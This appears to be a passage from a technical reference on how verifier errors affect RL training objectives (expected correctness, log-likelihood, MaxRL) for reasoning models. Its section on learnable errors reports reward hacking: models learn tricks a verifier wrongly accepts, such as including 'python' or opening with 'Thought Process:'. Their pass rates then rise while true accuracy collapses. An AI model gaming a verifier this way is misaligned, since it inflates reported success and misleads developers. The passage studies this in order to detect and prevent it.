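The argument for the logarithm depends on rare successes being real. A low pass rate may mean that a prompt is hard, but it may also mean that the answer key is wrong and the model rarely gives the same wrong answer. The few rollouts that pass may also be lucky guesses or verifier errors. The factor 1/p amplifies true and false successes alike, because it depends only on how often the verifier marks a rollout correct.

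Suppose a model solves a prompt in 1% of its rollouts, and the verifier accepts every correct answer and 2% of the wrong ones. The pass rate is then 0.01 + 0.99 · 0.02 = 0.0298, and about 66% of the accepted rollouts are false positives. The prompt gets a weight of 1 under expected correctness and about 34 under log-likelihood.

Within this prompt, the choice of objective doesn't change false positives' share of the weight on accepted rollouts. But in a batch with a second prompt whose error-free pass rate is 0.5, false positives account for 4% of the total weight on accepted rollouts under expected correctness and 33% under log-likelihood.

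MaxRL's weight stays below the group size N, which limits the damage from a false success. The table gives the prompt weights for the example and for two prompts whose answer keys are wrong, so every success on them is false.

| | Expected correctness | MaxRL, 16 rollouts | MaxRL, 128 rollouts | Log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The example, pass rate 0.0298 | 1 | 12.2 | 32.8 | 33.6 |
| Wrong key, matched once in 1,000 rollouts | 1 | 14.9 | 119 | 1,000 |
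| Wrong key, matched once in 10,000 rollouts | 1 | 15.0 | 126 | 10,000 |

With 16 rollouts, false positives account for 18% of the two-prompt batch's weight instead of 33%, but with 128 rollouts their share is back at 33%. On prompts like these, larger groups give false positives more weight.

### Errors that strike at random

The harm also depends on which answers the verifier gets wrong. Let c be the probability that a rollout is truly correct, f the share of wrong answers that the verifier accepts, and g the share of correct answers that it rejects. If the errors depend on nothing else about the rollout, then

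p = f + (1 − f − g) · c

and ∇p = (1 − f − g) · ∇c. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a review of 58 studies of verifier errors, use the same relation and write J for the factor 1 − f − g.

In the example, J is 0.98, so expected correctness still moves the model toward correct answers, 2% more slowly than with a perfect verifier. Two-thirds of the accepted rollouts are wrong, but they are a random sample of wrong rollouts, whose scores nearly cancel on average. Log-likelihood also moves the model in the right direction, but its weight on ∇c is 0.98/0.0298, or about 33, compared with 100 for a perfect verifier.

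That weight can't exceed J/f, which is 49 here, however hard the prompt is. Random false positives therefore weaken the logarithm's emphasis on hard prompts. The review cites a language-model judge that accepted 33.6% of wrong answers on MATH-500 and rejected 16.2% of correct ones. If those errors were random, log-likelihood would give the hardest prompts only about 1.7 times the weight of a prompt that the model solves half the time. The false positives would still add noise to every update.

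False negatives, which are correct rollouts that the verifier rejects, have a very different effect. With no false positives, p = (1 − g) · c, so

log p = log(1 − g) + log c

and the gradient is exactly what a perfect verifier would give. Expected correctness loses a fraction g of its gradient on the prompt. This matters because rule-based checkers for mathematics mostly err by rejecting. According to Gupta and Joshi, at least 99% of the answers they accept are right, but they accept only 86% to 93% of correct answers on average.

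False negatives can also be more common on hard problems. One verifier in the review, which had no reference answers, rejected 49% of correct responses on the hardest quarter of problems and 0.6% on the easiest quarter. With such a verifier, expected correctness would give the hardest problems about half their proper weight. Log-likelihood would make up for the rejections if the groups were large enough, so a strict verifier is a reason to favor it.

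Experiments with random reward errors mostly show moderate drops in accuracy. In one study from the review, flipping the rewards on 40% of questions lowered a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model's final score on MATH-500 from 75.9% to 72.0%. However, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model collapsed when only 30% were flipped.

*An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) tests randomly flipped rewards on programming tasks, drawing new errors each time a prompt comes up. Gupta and Joshi report that flipping all the rewards in up to 15% of groups kept the best validation reward within 2 points of the error-free run. Flipping 10% of individual rewards lowered it by 3.0 to 4.7 points.

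Prompts that the model never solves may explain part of this difference. Flipping every reward in a group of failures makes them all successes, so every advantage is still zero after mean subtraction. But flipping only one reward creates a single false success, which gets a large advantage, especially under MaxRL.

False positives also seem to do more harm than false negatives. *The Illusion of Diversity* (2026) retrains a 1.5-billion-parameter model using GRPO with injected errors and three random seeds. The model's average accuracy on six benchmarks was 48.4% without errors, 47.8% with 10% false negatives and 46.8% with 10% false positives. Gupta and Joshi cite a programming study that found the same asymmetry at equal J. The average gradient of expected correctness depends only on J, so it can't explain this asymmetry, but the noise from false successes in groups that should have had no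 successes might.

### Errors the model can learn to produce

Now suppose the 2% are all one kind of wrong answer, which the verifier always accepts. The model can then raise its pass rate by giving that answer more often. The next table, calculated for this reference, tracks a softmax with one score each for correct answers, accepted wrong answers and rejected wrong answers. It starts from the example's probabilities and follows the exact gradient.

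| Pass rate | Truly correct | False share of accepted rollouts |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 1% | 66% |
| 50% | 7% | 86% |
| 99% | 2% | 98% |

By the end, the model's pass rate is nearly perfect, but it correctly solves the prompt only 2% of the time, down from a peak of about 7.5%. The model goes through the same states under both objectives, but at different speeds. Reaching a pass rate of 50% takes about 25 units of time under expected correctness and 2.7 under log-likelihood. Log-likelihood is attractive on hard prompts because it speeds up learning, but it speeds up learning of the error just as much.

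Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, derive the general condition for this. Let s_G, s_H and s_N be the average score functions over correct rollouts, false positives and rejected rollouts, and let q be the false share of accepted rollouts. When training follows the exact gradient of expected correctness, q grows if and only if

(s_H − s_G) · (s_G − s_N) + q · ‖s_H − s_G‖² > 0

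The first term measures whether learning to give correct answers instead of rejected ones also favors false positives over correct answers. The second term grows with the share of false positives, because more common errors contribute more to the gradient. The same condition holds for log-likelihood on a single prompt.

In the three-score example, the first term is −1 and the second is 2q, so the false share grows whenever more than half of the accepted rollouts are false. With a false-positive rate of 2%, the false share grows if the model truly solves the prompt less than about 2% of the time, and shrinks above that rate. The risk is therefore greatest for rare successes, which are also the ones that log-likelihood amplifies. In a language model, a trick that works on one prompt may also spread to others through the shared parameters.

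In one set of arithmetic tasks in Gupta and Joshi's review, a verifier wrongly accepted responses containing the word "python", and true accuracy fell to 0.6%, compared with 85.6% for a run without the error. In another study in the review, a language-model judge accepted generic opening phrases, and 94% of the trained model's outputs became "Thought Process:".

In the arithmetic tasks, the accuracy the model lost depended on how often it used the trick at the start, multiplied by how much the trick raised its chance of a reward. The model didn't come to rely on a trick that worked only half the time. Expected correctness gives some protection against rare tricks, because a trick contributes to the gradient in proportion to how often the model uses it. Log-likelihood would remove much of that protection on prompts with few other successes. This prediction follows from the gradients, but nobody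 appears to have tested it.

A model doesn't always exploit a reward error that it could reach. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) examines programming tasks whose unit tests accept some wrong programs. According to Gupta and Joshi's summary, these tests inflated the training reward but left held-out accuracy practically unchanged, and false positives didn't become more common over 800 training steps.

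A developer can't identify false positives from the training record alone. Moya and colleagues prove that the prompts, rollouts, marks and gradients look the same whether the accepted answers are right or wrong. They propose auditing some accepted rollouts with an independent check and using the results to correct the update. For MaxRL, it would be sensible to start by auditing groups with a single success, since those successes get the largest advantages.

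### Wrong answer keys and mislabeled images

If the answer key is wrong, the verifier accepts one wrong answer and rejects every correct one. Mislabeled images cause the same problem in classification, where researchers compared close counterparts of the two objectives years ago. If a classifier gives the recorded label probability p, the mean absolute error is 2(1 − p), so minimizing it maximizes expected correctness. Minimizing cross-entropy maximizes log-likelihood.

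Ghosh, Kumar and Sastry proved in 2017 that mean absolute error tolerates a large share of wrong labels. Suppose there are C classes, a fraction η of the labels is wrong, and the errors fall evenly on the other classes. If the classifier gives the true class a probability of c, the recorded label has an average probability of

(1 − η) · c + η · (1 − c)/(C − 1) = η/(C − 1) + (1 − ηC/(C − 1)) · c

With ten classes and 40% wrong labels, this is 0.04 + 0.56c. Training on the recorded labels then has the same optimum as training on the true ones, but the average gradient is 56% as large.

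Cross-entropy has no such guarantee. If the classifier can't tell the images of a class apart, the optimum under cross-entropy in this example gives the true class a probability of 0.6, so it is still the most probable class. The greater danger is that a large network memorizes individual wrong labels. If the network gives a wrong label a probability of 0.001, cross-entropy multiplies that label's score function by 1. Expected correctness multiplies it by 0.001, so the image has almost no effect on training.

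Expected correctness would also almost ignore a correctly labeled image if the network gave its label an equally low probability. This is why training with the bounded loss is slow, and no function of p alone can distinguish such an image from a mislabeled one. In 2018, Zhang and Sabuncu reported that neural networks can perform poorly with mean absolute error on difficult datasets. They proposed generalized cross-entropy, (1 − p^q)/q, whose weight p^(q−1) is Zheng's power weight with γ = 1 − q.

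These results carry over to reasoning models only in part. The robustness proof assumes that errors fall evenly on all wrong answers, but people who write answer keys may make the same mistakes as models. In one study that Gupta and Joshi describe, researchers replaced correct keys with the model's own wrong answers. Average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks fell by 1.5 points when 10% of the keys were replaced and by 9.8 points when all of them were. However, 16.4% of the supposedly wrong answers were actually correct.

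Sampling gives reasoning models some protection that classifiers lack, because a model has to generate the wrong answer before training can reinforce it. *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?* (2026) therefore distinguishes active noisy labels, which the model can reach in its rollouts, from inactive ones. If the model matches a wrong label once in 10,000 rollouts, 99.8% of groups of 16 contain no match. The least plausible wrong labels, which cross-entropy amplifies the most, are therefore mostly inactive in training with small groups. A wrong label that matches a common mistake is more dangerous, because if the model makes that mistake in 5% of rollouts, 56% of groups of 16 contain at least one match.

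A wrong answer key can also make an easy prompt look hard. Suppose the model solves a problem 90% of the time, but the key lists a wrong answer that the model gives 1% of the time. The measured pass rate is then 0.01, so the log-likelihood objective gives the prompt a weight of 100. If one rollout in a group of 16 matches the key, MaxRL gives that wrong rollout an advantage of 15 and each correct rollout an advantage of −1.

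Wrong answer keys account for a larger share of the prompts with low pass rates as the model learns. Suppose 200 prompts have low pass rates at first, 180 because they are hard and 20 because their keys are wrong. Once the model has learned 160 of the hard ones, the share with wrong keys rises from 10% to half, unless the model has started to learn the wrong answers. A weight on rare successes that looks reasonable at the start of training can therefore become risky later. A developer could recheck the keys of prompts that still have low pass rates.

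### Right answers from faulty reasoning

Even a perfect answer key can't prevent spurious successes, in which the answer is right but the reasoning is wrong. Guu and colleagues faced this problem in 2017 when training a model to translate instructions into programs. The training data contained the result of each instruction but not the program. An instruction might say that the man in the yellow hat moves to the left of the woman in blue. A program that moves the person in the red shirt to position 1 could produce the right result by coincidence, and training on that program would teach the model that "yellow hat" means "red shirt". They found an average of at least 1,600 programs per example that gave the right result, and almost all were spurious.

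"From Language to Programs" argues that a model sampling from its own probabilities tends to find likely programs first and reinforce them, so if those programs are spurious, it may never find the right one. The paper proposes a randomized beam search, which builds many programs in parallel and keeps the most probable partial programs at each step, but sometimes picks a random one instead.

The other trouble is that likely programs dominate the gradient even when the search finds everything. Guu and colleagues replaced each successful program's share of the log-likelihood gradient with a smoothed share,

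q_β(z) = q(z)^β / Σ q(z′)^β

where q(z) is the original share and the sum covers all successful programs. They called this the meritocratic update. Setting β to 1 gives log-likelihood, and setting it to 0 treats all successful programs equally. In their example of a spurious program that is 100 times as probable as the right one, lowering β from 1 to 0.25 raises the right program's share of the gradient from 1% to 24%, and β = 0 raises it to 50%. Switching between expected correctness and log-likelihood can't do this.

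The table gives the median accuracy over five runs on sequences of five instructions, in three domains: mixing chemicals, rearranging shapes and moving people. All runs used the randomized beam search.

| Weights | Chemicals | Shapes | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected correctness | 0.0% | 0.6% | 0.0% |
| Log-likelihood (β = 1) | 48.3% | 34.3% | 33.5% |
| β = 0.25 | 48.9% | 29.0% | 29.7% |
| β = 0 | 46.3% | 23.5% | 42.4% |

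Guu and colleagues concluded that log-likelihood is a superior substitute for expected correctness. The gap in this comparison is very large, but the models started from random parameters, where nearly all pass rates are tiny. REINFORCE with some random exploration scored 44.6%, 37.3% and 33.9%, about as well as log-likelihood with ordinary beam search, which scored 47.3%, 32.2% and 32.5%. The exploration also distorted REINFORCE's gradient toward more even weights, so that comparison doesn't isolate the objective either.

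Training on log-likelihood also failed to keep spurious programs out. On one training example, the model trained with ordinary beam search put 88.7% of its probability on a single spurious program. It had a higher pass rate on that example than the model trained with β = 0, which spread its probability over several programs, including correct ones. At test time, the log-likelihood model's programs referred to people only by their position, never by their clothes.

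Equal weighting also has a weakness when spurious programs vastly outnumber correct ones. Guu and colleagues point out that the correct reading of "yellow hat" works in every example that mentions one, while spurious readings follow no consistent pattern, so training on some examples can correct errors learned from others. This suggests that log-likelihood could help, because it gives more influence to examples on which the current shortcut rarely works, and those examples may expose the shortcut. The added influence does harm if those examples have wrong answer keys.

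Recent work has measured spurious successes in much larger models. In *ContextRL*, Lu, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model that answers questions about images. Two larger models judged that 8.9% of the about 230,000 responses generated in training, or roughly 15% of those with the right answer, reached it through faulty reasoning. People who checked 1,000 of the flagged responses confirmed errors in 95.8%. One response gave the correct total of four horses only because the model missed a real horse and invented another.

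A better verifier can catch many of these cases. A 32-billion-parameter judge rejected 50% of a set of known spurious successes when it was given only the final answer, and 82% when it was given a full worked solution. Training with the full solutions raised average accuracy on eight benchmarks from 64.7% to 66.7%.

Lu and colleagues also fine-tuned the model on sets of 50,000 successful responses with different shares of spurious ones. Raising the share from zero to 30% lowered accuracy from 63.1% to 61.3% on one mathematics benchmark and from 78.6% to 77.0% on another, while accuracy on a set of high-resolution images hardly changed. These losses are small, but the fine-tuning weighted every response equally. If spurious successes are more common on hard prompts, the log-likelihood objective would give them a larger share of the total weight than their share of the responses.

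### A test of both objectives under verifier noise

Gupta and Joshi's review reports no experiment that compares expected correctness with log-likelihood under controlled verifier errors, and none seems to have appeared elsewhere. The error experiment in *The Illusion of Diversity* comes closest. It retrains GRPO and VEPO, a method that encourages variety among accepted responses, and VEPO stays about 2 points ahead at every error rate. But neither method maximizes either objective.

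In a direct test, researchers would train the same model with RLOO and MaxRL on problems whose answer keys people have checked. They would then add one kind of error at a time: random false negatives, random false positives, a trick that the verifier always accepts, and wrong keys taken from the model's own mistakes. Each method would need its own learning-rate sweep and several random seeds. Throughout training, the researchers would use a clean verifier to measure true accuracy separately for prompts with high and low starting pass rates.

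The experiment should also vary the group size, because this gives the clearest prediction. With random false negatives, more rollouts should help MaxRL keep its emphasis on hard prompts. With a rare trick that fools the grader, or with wrong answer keys, going from 16 to 128 rollouts should make MaxRL learn the errors faster relative to everything else in the batch. RLOO's average gradient would stay the same, so if its true accuracy fell as much as MaxRL's with larger groups, the weight 1/p would not be the cause of the drop.
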